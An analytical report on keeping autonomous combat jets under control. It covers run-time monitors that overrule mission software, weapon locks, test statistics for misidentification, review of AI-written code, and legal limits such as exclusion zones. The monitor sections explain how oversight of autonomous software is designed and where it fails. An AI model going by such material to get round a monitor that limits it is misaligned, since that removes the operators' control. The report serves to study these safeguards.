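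By early 2026 Russian forces were fitting attack drones with terminals for Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX, which gave their operators a long-range link that was hard to jam. In February Ukraine's government and SpaceX responded by letting only registered terminals work over Ukraine. Russian units lost service, and so, reportedly, did some Ukrainian units that had not registered their terminals in time. Restricting a link to registered terminals can cut off a state's own forces if the register is incomplete. A state that commands its jets through a private network also needs the company's cooperation to recall them.

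## Enforcing the limits on board and testing that they hold

A border or an expiry time in the commander's order works only if the aircraft's software enforces it. The software of the US Navy's Fire Scout, for example, failed to carry out its lost-link procedure. Engineers can put a separate device on board to enforce the limits, and they can test the aircraft until the remaining risk is small enough for a commander to accept. The device works well for limits on area, time and number of weapons, but it does little to ensure that the aircraft attacks the right object, so testing has to focus mainly on target identification.

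### A simple program that overrules a complex one

A run-time monitor is simple, separately tested software that watches a complex system and overrides it before it breaks a limit. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the principle in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. Nobody can test every response of software that plans routes and picks out targets, but a program that compares the aircraft's position with a border is short enough for engineers to check almost completely, sometimes by mathematical proof.

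On the patrol jet, the monitor might repeat its check 20 times a second. Suppose the mission software proposes a hard turn towards a contact near the eastern edge of the box. The monitor calculates where that turn would put the jet a moment later, and whether the jet could still turn back from there without crossing the edge. If so, the monitor passes the command to the flight controls. Otherwise it rejects the command and switches to the fallback, a standard turn towards the middle of the box. The mission software gets control back once the jet is well inside. Designers might also program the jet to return home after the third override, since repeated overrides suggest something is wrong.

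The monitor has to start the fallback turn early enough to keep the jet inside the boundary, because a fast aircraft needs kilometres to turn. The calculation of when to start assumes that the jet will fly the turn as predicted, so test crews have to try the turn at every weight and speed the jet might have on a mission.

Weapon release is easier to guard because the fallback is not to fire. Before the release signal reaches the missile, the monitor could check the shot against the order's limits on area, time, number of missiles and civil transponder signals, and confirm that the jet's authority to attack has not lapsed. It should also check that the missile would reach its target inside the box, because a jet inside the box could still fire a missile out of it.

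The monitor needs its own processor and power supply and, where possible, its own sensors. If it shares a satellite receiver with the mission software and the receiver gives a false position, both will use the same false position. The mission software must not be able to change the monitor's limits. Designers can require an approval signal from the monitor for each shot, so that the aircraft cannot fire if the monitor fails.

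### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

American F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, typically after losing consciousness in a hard turn or while concentrating on something else. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of them.

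The system continuously uses the aircraft's position, speed and attitude to predict the path of one recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at roughly 5 g. It compares that path with the highest ground the aircraft might pass over, taken from a stored terrain map, plus a safety margin. It intervenes only when the recovery would barely clear that margin, and then it rolls the aircraft level, pulls up and hands control back. Defence Blog notes that the pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the system.

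The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, though its page is undated and the total may have risen. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that the fourth confirmed save was of a pilot who had passed out. He could not have recovered the aircraft himself, so cases like his are strong evidence that the system works.

A nuisance activation is a recovery that begins while the pilot still has the situation under control. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose and fly low through valleys, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore made doing no harm the system's first priority, not impeding the pilot its second, and preventing collisions its third. In flight research by the Air Force and NASA, pilots generally considered a recovery a nuisance if it began with more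 than about 1.5 seconds to spare, which leaves the system little time to act. The public record has much more about saves than about nuisance activations, so outsiders cannot work out how many nuisance activations have occurred for each life saved.

If the monitor on an uncrewed jet kept breaking off attacks near the edge of the box, the squadron would want its margins reduced or the monitor switched off, even with no pilot on board to be annoyed by it. A pilot may have a good reason to override Auto GCAS, for instance if the map is wrong. On an uncrewed jet, only an authenticated order from a person should be able to override the monitor, because a monitor that the mission software could override would be pointless.

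The idea has begun to move into civil aviation. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2024) evaluated a ground-collision avoidance system for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (2024) is a roadmap for certifying such systems on small aeroplanes. Civil certification would help a state wanting to copy the method, because it requires a manufacturer to show an outside authority that the device is safe.

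### How far from the border the monitor must act

The ground in front of an F-16 is like the border of a patrol area in that both stay where the map puts them. The monitor's task is therefore mostly geometry. In a level turn, the radius depends on the speed *v*, the bank angle and the acceleration due to gravity *g*:

turn radius = *v*² ÷ (*g* × tan(bank angle))

At 250 metres per second (900 km an hour) and 60 degrees of bank, the turn radius is 62,500 ÷ (9.81 × 1.73), or about 3.7 km. A jet flying straight at the border needs that much room to turn parallel to it. If the monitor and the flight controls take two seconds to react and roll the jet into the turn, the jet covers another 500 metres, so the monitor must act about 4.2 km before the border.

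| Approach to the border at 250 m/s | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| Head-on, 60 degrees of bank | 4.2 km |
| Head-on, 60 degrees of bank, with a 30 m/s tailwind | 5.0 km |
| Head-on, damaged jet limited to 30 degrees of bank | 11.5 km |
| At a shallow angle of 30 degrees to the border, 60 degrees of bank | 0.7 km |

A monitor that always acted 4.2 km from the border would cause many nuisance activations, because a jet flying almost parallel to the border can safely go much closer. It would also act too late to stop a damaged jet from crossing. The monitor therefore has to keep recalculating the distance at which it acts, using the jet's current course and condition and the wind, which makes it slightly more complex.

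Uncertainty about the jet's position increases the distance from the border at which the monitor must act. After two hours on inertial navigation alone, the jet may be 4 km from where its computer places it, so the monitor would have to act 8.2 km before the border if the jet were flying straight towards it. In a square box of 5,000 square km, that would leave about 3,000 square km in which the jet could fly in any direction without an override. A commander who needed the whole box could ask for permission to use a larger one, if the airspace around it were empty enough.

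### Rockets and nuclear weapons

Rocket launches use a harsher fallback, because a rocket that goes off course can threaten a town within seconds. For decades a safety officer watched the flight on a screen and could destroy the rocket by radio command. Several launch companies now leave this decision to an onboard device. SpaceX first relied on one for a Falcon 9 launch from Florida in February 2017. Safety staff load the device with boundary lines that wreckage must not cross. Using its own computer and navigation receivers, the device repeatedly calculates where the rocket would fall if its engines stopped at that moment. If that point crosses a line, the device ends the flight, and the rocket's guidance software cannot override it.

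Flight termination has failed both by destroying a healthy rocket and by destroying one too slowly. In May 2017 safety officers destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron, which was flying normally, because they lost its position data after a contractor misconfigured the ground equipment. In April 2023 the termination system on SpaceX's first full Starship fired its charges, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. Any fallback that nobody has tested on the real vehicle could likewise fail to stop an aircraft, even if the monitor correctly triggers it on time.

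Coded locks on nuclear weapons guard the weapon itself. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces held many of the weapons. The arming circuit stays open until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. Other safety devices let electricity reach the detonators only after receiving a particular pattern of pulses, which lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Some weapons also stay unarmed until their sensors detect the acceleration or free fall of a real attack.

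Because these locks are inside the weapon, someone who steals the aircraft or corrupts its software still cannot use the bomb. A state could fit a similar lock to the missiles on an uncrewed jet. The US Air Force promises that a CCA will not release weapons without a human decision. If the release circuit closed only when it received a code from an operator, an inspector could verify that promise by examining the wiring. A safeguard that exists only in software is much weaker, since one update can remove it from every jet overnight.

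On a fully autonomous patrol, the lock would provide less control because planners would have to load the code before take-off. The lock could then enforce the permitted times and the number of missiles, but nobody would have to consent to each individual shot.

Locks also depend on people who want them to work. Bruce Blair, a former nuclear missile crew officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Even if Blair was wrong, a commander who fears that jamming or a lost code will leave his jets defenceless has a motive to bypass the lock, and inspectors should look for signs that this has happened.

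### What a monitor cannot check

Auto GCAS, a flight termination system and a coded lock all compare a measurement or a code with something people fixed in advance. None of them can establish whether a missile is aimed at the right target. An F-16 can carry a map of the terrain, but no map made before the flight shows where each airliner and friendly fighter will be at a given moment. A monitor can block a shot at an aircraft that sends a civil or friendly signal, but it has nothing to compare if the aircraft sends no signal.

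A second recognition program added to check the first would be about as complex, so nobody could test it exhaustively either. A jet could therefore shoot down an airliner while staying within its permitted area, hours and number of missiles, even though every check in the monitor worked correctly. The state has to find out in advance how often the identification software would make this mistake.

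### Legal review before the purchase

Article 36 of the 1977 Protocol requires states that are party to it to determine, before they adopt a new weapon, whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party, but its own rules have required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by its nature, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects.

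The last question is easy to answer for a rifle, because the soldier aims it, but for an autonomous jet the answer depends on the error rates of its software. The lawyers therefore cannot finish their review until the engineers have produced test results. A useful review would approve the jet only for stated conditions, such as a particular software version over open sea with little civil traffic. Those conditions would become limits that a mission commander may tighten but not exceed.

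Article 36 does not prescribe a review method or require states to publish their findings, and only a minority of states are known to carry out such reviews regularly. The review concerns the weapon's normal expected use, so it does not settle whether a particular patrol is lawful.

### Software pilots in a real F-16

Test teams normally begin in simulation, because a computer can run thousands of encounters in a night, including ones that would be too dangerous or too secret to fly. *The limit does not exist* (Conrad, 2026) describes an exercise in March 2026 in which members of five American services used simulators for operational tests that live flying could not accomplish. Later trials on a range add real weather, real sensors and radios that fail. Testers can also send up target drones, jam the links and fly an aircraft with a civil transponder through the area.

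The most informative public trials of software pilots used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 operated by the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft or let an experimental program fly it. Like a run-time monitor, the system disengages the program if it exceeds set limits, and the ordinary flight controls take over. Two safety pilots aboard can also disengage the program by hand.

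The software came from a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In August 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five simulated fights to nil. However, the program had perfect information about the other aircraft's position and took head-on gun shots that the Air Force's training rules forbid. Such software first flew in the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulation results.

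By September 2023 the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 at close range. The jets passed within about 600 metres of each other at up to 1,900 km an hour. DARPA did not disclose who won, but said the safety pilots never had to disengage the software during the dogfights.

The X-62A trials are good evidence that learned software can fly hard manoeuvres near another aircraft when a monitor and two safety pilots can stop it. They provide almost no evidence about identification, because there was only one opponent and everyone knew which aircraft it was. An uncrewed jet has no safety pilots, so its monitor must also catch whatever they would have caught.

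### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a jet goes through *n* trials without a wrong attack. The true failure rate *p* may still be above zero, because a run of good luck is possible. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95 per cent level is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large

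| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.1 million | 1 in 365,000 |

The Air Force announced two missile shots by CCAs in 2026, one by each type. Even if both had come from the same aircraft with the same software, they would exclude only failure rates above 78 per cent. The X-62A's 21 flights would exclude rates above 13 per cent if they counted as a single series without failures, but the team was rewriting the software between flights.

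Testers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show that the jet wrongly attacks no more than one protected aircraft in 10,000. That would take more than four years at 20 live encounters a day. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 encounters. In practice, the engineers would fix the fault, and the count would start again with the new software.

Even 30,000 clean trials may not satisfy a government. In the earlier example, 500 jets each fly one patrol a day and meet an average of 0.2 protected aircraft per flight, or 100 a day across the fleet. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would lead to a wrong attack about every 100 days. To show that the fleet would make at most one wrong attack in ten years, testers would need the 1.1 million clean encounters in the last row of the table.

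Supporters of autonomy can fairly object that no air force demands this of its pilots. If the standard is a crew that misidentifies one aircraft in 100 under the same conditions, 300 trials without a misidentification are enough to show that the software is no worse. A test programme of that size is achievable, and the standard matches the HPCR Manual's requirement of performance comparable to a crewed aircraft. The objection is weaker for a large fleet, because all 500 jets would share any fault in the software.

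The monitor reduces the number of trials needed for the limits it can enforce. If it reliably stops the jet at the border, testers do not have to show that the mission software would never try to cross. They can test the monitor instead, which is much simpler, and spend most of their flying hours on identification.

### Why combat is hard to sample

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the encounters the jet will have in use. Independence is easy to overestimate. A simulator can turn 30 recorded flights into 30,000 by varying the weather and angles, but if the software misreads the radar echo of an airliner type absent from all 30, none of the variations will reveal the error.

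Combat also produces situations that the tests did not include. Suppose that one encounter in 100 is of an unexpected kind, such as an airliner with a failed transponder and an engine on fire, and that the software wrongly attacks in a tenth of these. Those cases alone would cause one wrong attack per 1,000 encounters. Even if the software had made no errors in 30,000 trials of the expected kinds, its real failure rate would be ten times the bound the testers had reported.

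Once enemies find conditions in which the software fails, they will try to create those conditions every time, so the average failure rate no longer predicts much. Directive 3000.09 calls for tests against an adaptive adversary. One way to do this is to pay a separate team to defeat the jet, give it the software and several months, and measure how long it takes to find each new weakness. If the team finds none, that is useful evidence, but it cannot be converted into a percentage chance of failure.

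Live trials can still test the simulator. Before each flight, the engineers write down what the simulator predicts the software will do, including its mistakes. If the jet behaves differently in many of the flights, the 30,000 simulated successes are weak evidence. If the predictions hold in several hundred varied flights, the engineers have reason to rely on the simulator for similar conditions, but not for a new enemy tactic.

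### When an update reopens the case

A series of clean trials is evidence only about the software version tested, so strictly, any change restarts the count. An air force that updated its jets every month would then need 1,000 clean trials a day, and it would be tempted to leave known faults uncorrected to avoid the work. Directive 3000.09 takes a more practical approach, requiring testing after changes to make sure that they have not weakened the safety features, and more testing when the operating environment changes. The table shows one way to divide the work.

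| Change | What the state should repeat |
|---|---|
| New communication keys or a corrected terrain map | Checks of the new data and of the monitor's response to them |
| A repair to the route planning, with the monitor unchanged | Automated runs of all earlier scenarios, then a few flights |
| New target images, a retrained classifier or a different firing threshold | The full identification trials, and the legal review |
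| A change to the monitor, its fallback or the weapon lock | Tests of every limit, on the ground and in flight |
| The same software in a new aircraft or region | Trials in the new conditions |

The last row matters especially for the American programme. The Air Force owns a standard interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), that separates the mission software from the aircraft. In early 2026 RTX Collins used it to integrate its software with the YFQ-42, and Shield AI did the same with the YFQ-44. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, this demonstrated that mission software "can be decoupled from specific vehicle hardware". Taylor (2026) reports in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* that Shield AI's first flight on the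 jet included mid-mission updates.

The Air Force wants this separation partly so that suppliers keep competing. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes two six-month competitive phases, which begin with the three suppliers that hold production options. Two aircraft and three suppliers make six possible combinations. If each supplier delivered a new version every three months, the Air Force would have 24 combinations to test in a year, requiring 720,000 clean encounters at 30,000 each.

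Software that is compatible with a new aircraft may still not work correctly in it. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off. Its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The new rocket built up horizontal speed much faster, which produced a number too large for the memory reserved for it. The main and backup navigation units ran the same software, and both shut down. A CCA's mission software could fail in a similar way in a jet with a wider turn or a slower sensor, even if the interface passed every message correctly.

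A common interface could also save a lot of testing. If the run-time monitor is on the aircraft's side of the interface, the state can keep the same monitor and weapon lock when it changes the mission software, and most of the evidence about borders, times and missile counts will still apply. The state will need new evidence about identification, because each supplier's software may recognise aircraft differently.

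### Code that AI has written

Updates are likely to arrive faster as programmers use AI to write them. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. Such code must go through the same or similar reviews and tests as code that people wrote. The developers remain fully accountable for it (Harper, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026).

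Each project must also record which AI models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test its software. If a fault appears, investigators could then look for the same fault in everything else the model had generated.

The instruction exempts software developed with certain research and prototype funds until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Whether the instruction covers the software on a CCA prototype therefore depends on which budget funded it. The instruction clearly covers production aircraft.

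Human review works best on short programs. A careful engineer can read and understand all of a small monitor, but may approve 50,000 lines of new route-planning code without fully understanding them, much as the Patriot crews approved their tracks. Project managers also have a reason to keep the safety-critical category small. An air force should put the identification software in that category from the start, since no monitor can correct its mistakes.

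For software that uses AI, such as a trained classifier, the instruction requires measurable benchmarks before deployment and continuous monitoring of performance in operation. Monitoring a target classifier is difficult because somebody has to establish what each contact really was, and in war that may take weeks or never happen.

The instruction also directs operational testers to accept automated results as evidence if they are realistic enough. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the staff of the Pentagon's independent operational test office cut by about half. The office may now have too few people to judge whether the simulation was realistic for every update.

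### Emerald Flag

The Air Force is gathering evidence quickly. In a July 2026 exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, its operational test centre used a new rapid process to observe CCAs flying with crewed aircraft. The centre's commander said such exercises can supply data for fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process" (MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*). After an earlier exercise, the commander of the unit that flies the CCAs spoke of learning "at a speed and risk tolerance accepted by the USAF's most senior leaders" (Edwards Air Force Base's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise*). Operators who use a jet early do find faults that engineers overlook, but a run of successful sorties could persuade senior officers to field the jet before anyone has measured its rare failures.

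In early December two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 2,870 km from Creech to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Emerald Flag usually focuses on new networks and command systems, which CCAs will depend on (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the unit preparing the jets for service, had said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of a complete CCA attack sequence. He expected to learn whether the radio and "the button I push to say 'target'" work, and how far pilots trust the aircraft.

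Four jets in one exercise cannot produce thousands of independent encounters, so Emerald Flag will provide little evidence about rare misidentifications. It is better suited to finding faults in how systems work together, such as a "hold" order that one jet receives and another does not. The testers could learn a good deal by cutting the links without warning, feeding one jet a false position near the edge of its area, and sending an unannounced aircraft with a civil transponder through the fight.

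DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the Air Force declined to discuss its test plans or desired outcomes beforehand and promised only "limited details" afterwards. Some of this secrecy is justified, since an enemy could use a list of failed tests. But if nobody outside the programme has seen the criteria for success, the programme can adjust them after the flights. The Air Force could avoid both problems by giving the independent test office and the armed services committees of Congress the criteria before the first sortie and the results afterwards.

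## Which environments the precedents carry over to

Ships' guns, missile batteries and cruise missiles have worked automatically for decades, but only in certain environments and against certain kinds of target. They are precedents only for similar conditions, so a state that borrows their methods for a fighter has to know which of those conditions the fighter would share.

### Where states have accepted automatic fire

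Governments have bought and used weapons such as Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, and have mostly kept them out of talks on banning autonomous weapons. Six conditions made these weapons easier to accept. Few systems met all six, but most met several.

| Condition | How it helped existing systems | What happens to it on an autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Few civilians | A warship can often keep clear of civil traffic | Kept over an empty sea or desert, lost elsewhere |
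| Distinctive military targets | No airliner flies like an anti-ship missile | Kept for radars and fixed sites, mostly lost against fighters |
| Small area | Phalanx covers only a few kilometres around the ship | Lost, unless the order and an onboard monitor confine the jet |
| Short periods | Crews can switch on automatic fire for a single raid | Partly kept, since a patrol lasts hours, not minutes |
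| Defensive purpose | The weapon fires only at objects that threaten what it protects | Lost when the aircraft goes looking for targets |
| Crew nearby | People can see what is around them and switch the weapon off | Lost whenever the link fails |

The defensive purpose matters politically, and it also makes identification easier. A ship's gun only has to deal with objects flying at the ship, and something skimming the waves towards a warship at 300 metres per second is almost certainly a missile. A fighter on patrol encounters all the traffic in the area. More of its contacts are harmless, so any identification is less certain.

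Movement undermines several conditions at once. The crew of an anchored ship or a dug-in battery can learn the local air routes over weeks, but a jet flying at 900 km an hour covers 150 km in ten minutes, enough to take it from empty sea to a busy coast.

Even a ground battery can lose its advantages by moving. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iranian investigators said the crew had moved the unit and not realigned it, so its display showed directions wrong by more than 100 degrees. Canada and Ukraine considered Iran's account inadequate. The unit was also near an international airport that Iran had left open, so even with correct alignment it would not have met the first condition, that few civilians be present.

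### The objection that fixed defences are no precedent

Several governments distinguish their existing automatic weapons from the ones they worry about. *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), written for PAX, collects the positions of European states. Norway said that highly automatic weapons already in use operate within "such tightly constrained spatial and temporal limits" that they are not fully autonomous. France said that existing automatic systems do not count as lethal autonomous weapons, and Britain wanted them left out of the discussion. Spain distinguished between offensive and defensive weapons.

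Critics of autonomous aircraft can cite these statements in support of their case. A government that accepted a gun because it was fixed to a ship and fired only at missiles has not agreed to a jet that seeks out targets. Poland told the Geneva talks that obeying the law would become harder as autonomous weapons took on more complex tasks in more dynamic environments.

Critics also point out that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A captain who switches on Phalanx does not know when it will fire either, but he knows that it will fire close to his ship at something flying towards it. The commander of a roaming jet knows much less about where it will fire and at what.

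The United States once drew a similar line. Schmitt and Thurnher quote Pentagon talking points written to explain the first version of Directive 3000.09. These said there were no plans for lethal autonomous weapons except supervised ones for the local defence of crewed vehicles or installations, but allowed that the policy could change as the technology developed. The 2023 directive extended the exemption from senior review to supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles. The change is small, but critics fear this kind of gradual widening, in which each exception becomes the precedent for the next.

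Another part of the objection is that past practice does not prove control was adequate. If Bode and Watts are right about Patriot, copying its methods would repeat a failure that governments had got used to.

Decades of using systems such as Phalanx also do not create a legal right to field autonomous aircraft that roam and attack. Customary law depends on what states believe the law requires, and states that fielded Phalanx while insisting it was a separate kind of weapon have expressed no such belief about roaming attackers.

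This last argument is weaker than it seems because, on the traditional view, states may do whatever no rule forbids, so they don't need a custom that permits autonomous aircraft. The general law on attacks applies to these aircraft whether or not anything like them has flown before.

### Confining an aircraft to comparable conditions

Supporters reply that most of the six conditions depend on where the weapon is used and for what task, and that a commander can choose both. Neither Norway's own test nor Italy's requires the weapon to be stationary. Norway's called for tight limits on space and time, which an order and an onboard monitor can impose on a jet. Italy accepted "highly automated" systems if people set the type of target, the area and the duration beforehand.

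Some accepted weapons are offensive, such as cruise missiles, which attack distant targets. The Netherlands classed Israel's Harpy as an autonomous weapon but still saw possible military advantages in such weapons, as long as people kept meaningful control in the wider process of choosing targets and deciding to launch.

Homing torpedoes are an older example. The German T5, in service from 1943, ran straight for a short distance and then turned towards the noise of a ship's propellers. Submarine crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing, in case it turned on them. The T5 moved, found its own target, attacked it and could not be recalled. But it ran for only about 5.7 km, or eight minutes. The IIHL's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) forbids torpedoes that do not sink or otherwise become harmless at the end of their run.

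The British Brimstone missile is better evidence that what is acceptable depends on the environment. Its radar seeker can search a chosen area and pick out armoured vehicles on its own. In Afghanistan, where the missile would be used among villages, British rules of engagement required a person to guide it to its target, so the manufacturer added a laser seeker and aircrews aimed the missile by hand. In September 2011 the Royal Air Force trusted the automatic seeker in the empty Libyan desert, where its Tornados fired a salvo of the original version at armoured vehicles.

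Trsek expects software to distinguish "things" such as tanks, missile launchers and fighter aircraft well before it can tell a combatant from a civilian on the ground. He therefore proposes using it for air-to-air combat and attacks on fixed targets behind the front, which he calls more "sterile" environments. That description fits a desert runway much better than the sky over a shipping lane, since Trsek's own two case studies are the shooting down of friendly helicopters in a no-fly zone and of an airliner in a civil air corridor.

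Confining the aircraft to a patrol area also does not confine the distant sensors that may supply its targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system. Under that definition, a commander would have to know the conditions at each sensor as well as over the patrol area.

The critics are right that acceptance is not proof of adequate control, and the record of Patriot supports them. But a state needs the precedents as evidence that a method works under certain conditions, not as permission. This evidence can carry over to an aircraft that meets the same conditions, so whether the precedents apply depends on the mission.

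### What an exclusion zone does

A warring state can try to create a suitable environment by declaring an exclusion zone, an area of sea and the airspace above, which it tells others to avoid. Such zones usually extend over international waters, where airliners and merchant ships have a right to be. International airspace starts at the outer edge of a state's territorial sea, according to Melzer and Boothby's *Law of Air and Missile Warfare*, a course manual for the Swiss defence department.

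Declaring a zone warns traffic but does not make everything inside a lawful target. Under the San Remo Manual the same law applies inside and outside the zone, and a state cannot escape its duties by declaring one. An airliner that strays in is still an airliner. The manual also sets conditions:

- The state must publicly declare the zone's start, duration, location and extent, and the restrictions in it.
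- The zone may be no larger and last no longer than military necessity and proportionality strictly require.
- The state must have due regard for neutral states' use of the sea.
- It must provide safe passage for neutral ships and aircraft where the zone seriously impedes access to a neutral coast, and normally also where it cuts across ordinary routes.

The size limit matters for autonomous aircraft because a state whose software cannot tell an airliner from a bomber might want to close a large part of an ocean. That shortcoming in the software is a poor argument that so large a closure is strictly necessary.

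In 1946, before the manual was written, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Germany had broken the law by sinking neutral ships without warning in zones it had proclaimed. The judges did not count this towards Admiral Karl Dönitz's sentence, partly because Britain and the United States had used submarines in a similar way. In 1982 Britain declared a zone of 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands and announced that it would treat any military or civil aircraft found there without permission as hostile. Under the manual, that announcement alone could not have made an airliner a lawful target.

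A zone does not protect enemy forces outside it either. A British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano outside the zone, killing 323 people, and most lawyers accept that an enemy warship was a lawful target there too.

A programmer can turn this into a simple rule. The software may require a target to be inside the zone before firing on it, but must not treat the target's presence there as evidence that it is hostile.

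A second difficulty is that the legal procedures depend on communication with the other aircraft. The San Remo Manual advises states to issue a notice to pilots with radio frequencies, transponder codes, restrictions on height, course and speed, and procedures for answering a military call. Forces should then use every available means to identify and warn a civil aircraft that enters the area, including radio calls, its flight plan, air traffic control and interception. Under the manual, a civil aircraft can become a military objective by refusing an order to identify itself or to divert. A jet under radio silence cannot give that order, so its software can never establish that the other aircraft has refused, even if that aircraft stays silent.

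A well-publicised zone helps with identification because it reduces traffic. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts over a sea, 5 per cent of them hostile, 83 per cent of the contacts that the software flagged as hostile were in fact hostile. If the zone diverted nine in ten of the other aircraft, this would rise to 98 per cent. However, the aircraft that still entered would be unusual ones, such as those with broken radios, those in an emergency or those whose crews had missed the notice. If the software wrongly flagged 10 per cent of these aircraft instead of 1 per cent, the figure would fall back to 83 per cent, the same as without the zone.

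### Five missions

Four of the seven tests depend mainly on the state's organisation and the aircraft's design. A state can name a commander, load a limited task, authenticate its orders and keep a record whether the aircraft is flying over a town or an ocean. The environment mostly affects the other three tests: identification, predictable behaviour, and authority that expires or can be revoked. The table applies all seven to a fully autonomous aircraft on five missions. The choice of the weakest test and the verdicts are this report's judgement.

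| Mission | Closest precedent | Test most likely to fail | Extra restriction that might cure it | Do the methods carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed military target | Tomahawk cruise missile | Identified target, because the file is old | Recent imagery, a second check before release, no substitute targets | Yes |
| Radar suppression | Harpy loitering munition | Identified target, because a signal does not show whose radar it is or what stands beside it | Fire only while the radar transmits, away from listed friendly radars and protected sites | Mostly, in open country |
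| Air patrol over a declared sea zone | Harpy for the search, naval mines for the expiry | Revocable or expiring authority | Authority that lapses within minutes without contact | Partly, while contact lasts |
| Air combat amid civil traffic | Aegis in automatic mode | Identified target | A person with a live civil traffic picture approves each shot | Not without that person |
| Support of troops in a town | Laser-guided Brimstone, aimed by a person | Known or predictable behaviour | A person selects each target and watches until impact | Not without that person |

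In the last two rows the restriction would cure the failure only by ending full autonomy, since a person would again choose the target.

**A fixed military target** is the easiest case because planners have already chosen it. An aircraft may do better than a missile here, since it can check the site's current state with a camera and bring its bombs home if it sees something that is not in the target file, such as a new fence or a row of school buses. The danger is that someone widens the task. Trsek would like autonomous aircraft to cooperate against "emerging or dynamic threats" as well as planned ones. If an aircraft may add a newly discovered missile battery to its list, the relevant precedent is the Harpy, not the Tomahawk, and there is more uncertainty about where the battery is parked.

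**Radar suppression** gives the software a clear signal to recognise, but attacks on radars can still go wrong, as two incidents show. In March 2003 an American F-16 crew fired an anti-radar missile at an American Patriot battery's radar in Iraq, though nobody was hurt. In April 1999 an American missile meant for a Yugoslav air-defence radar hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, although Bulgaria was not at war.

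An aircraft has an advantage over a missile when the radar stops transmitting, because it can hold its weapon and wait. Its planners can also load the positions of friendly radars, though a mobile battery may have moved since. The restriction on protected sites would let an enemy shield a radar by parking it beside a hospital. Placing it there is unlawful, but an attacker would still have to weigh the harm to the patients.

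**A patrol over a declared zone** meets two of the six conditions reasonably well: there are few civilians and, if the monitor works, the area is bounded. Identification can still fail, because airliners cross even an almost empty ocean. In April 1982, before Britain had extended its zone to aircraft, radar operators in the British task force heading for the Falklands detected a high, fast aircraft approaching the ships. An Argentine Boeing 707 had been shadowing them, and Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward had permission to shoot it down. By his later account, he asked shortly before firing whether an airliner might be there, and an officer found that the aircraft was on a straight line from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. Woodward told the ships to hold their fire, and the aircraft turned out to be a Brazilian airliner.

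An autonomous jet could make Woodward's check if planners had loaded the airline routes and made the check compulsory. But the check would not help if a flight had left its route to avoid a storm, because only someone in contact with air traffic control would know that in time. Expiring authority is therefore the most useful restriction on this mission, because it limits how long the jet can act without such a person.

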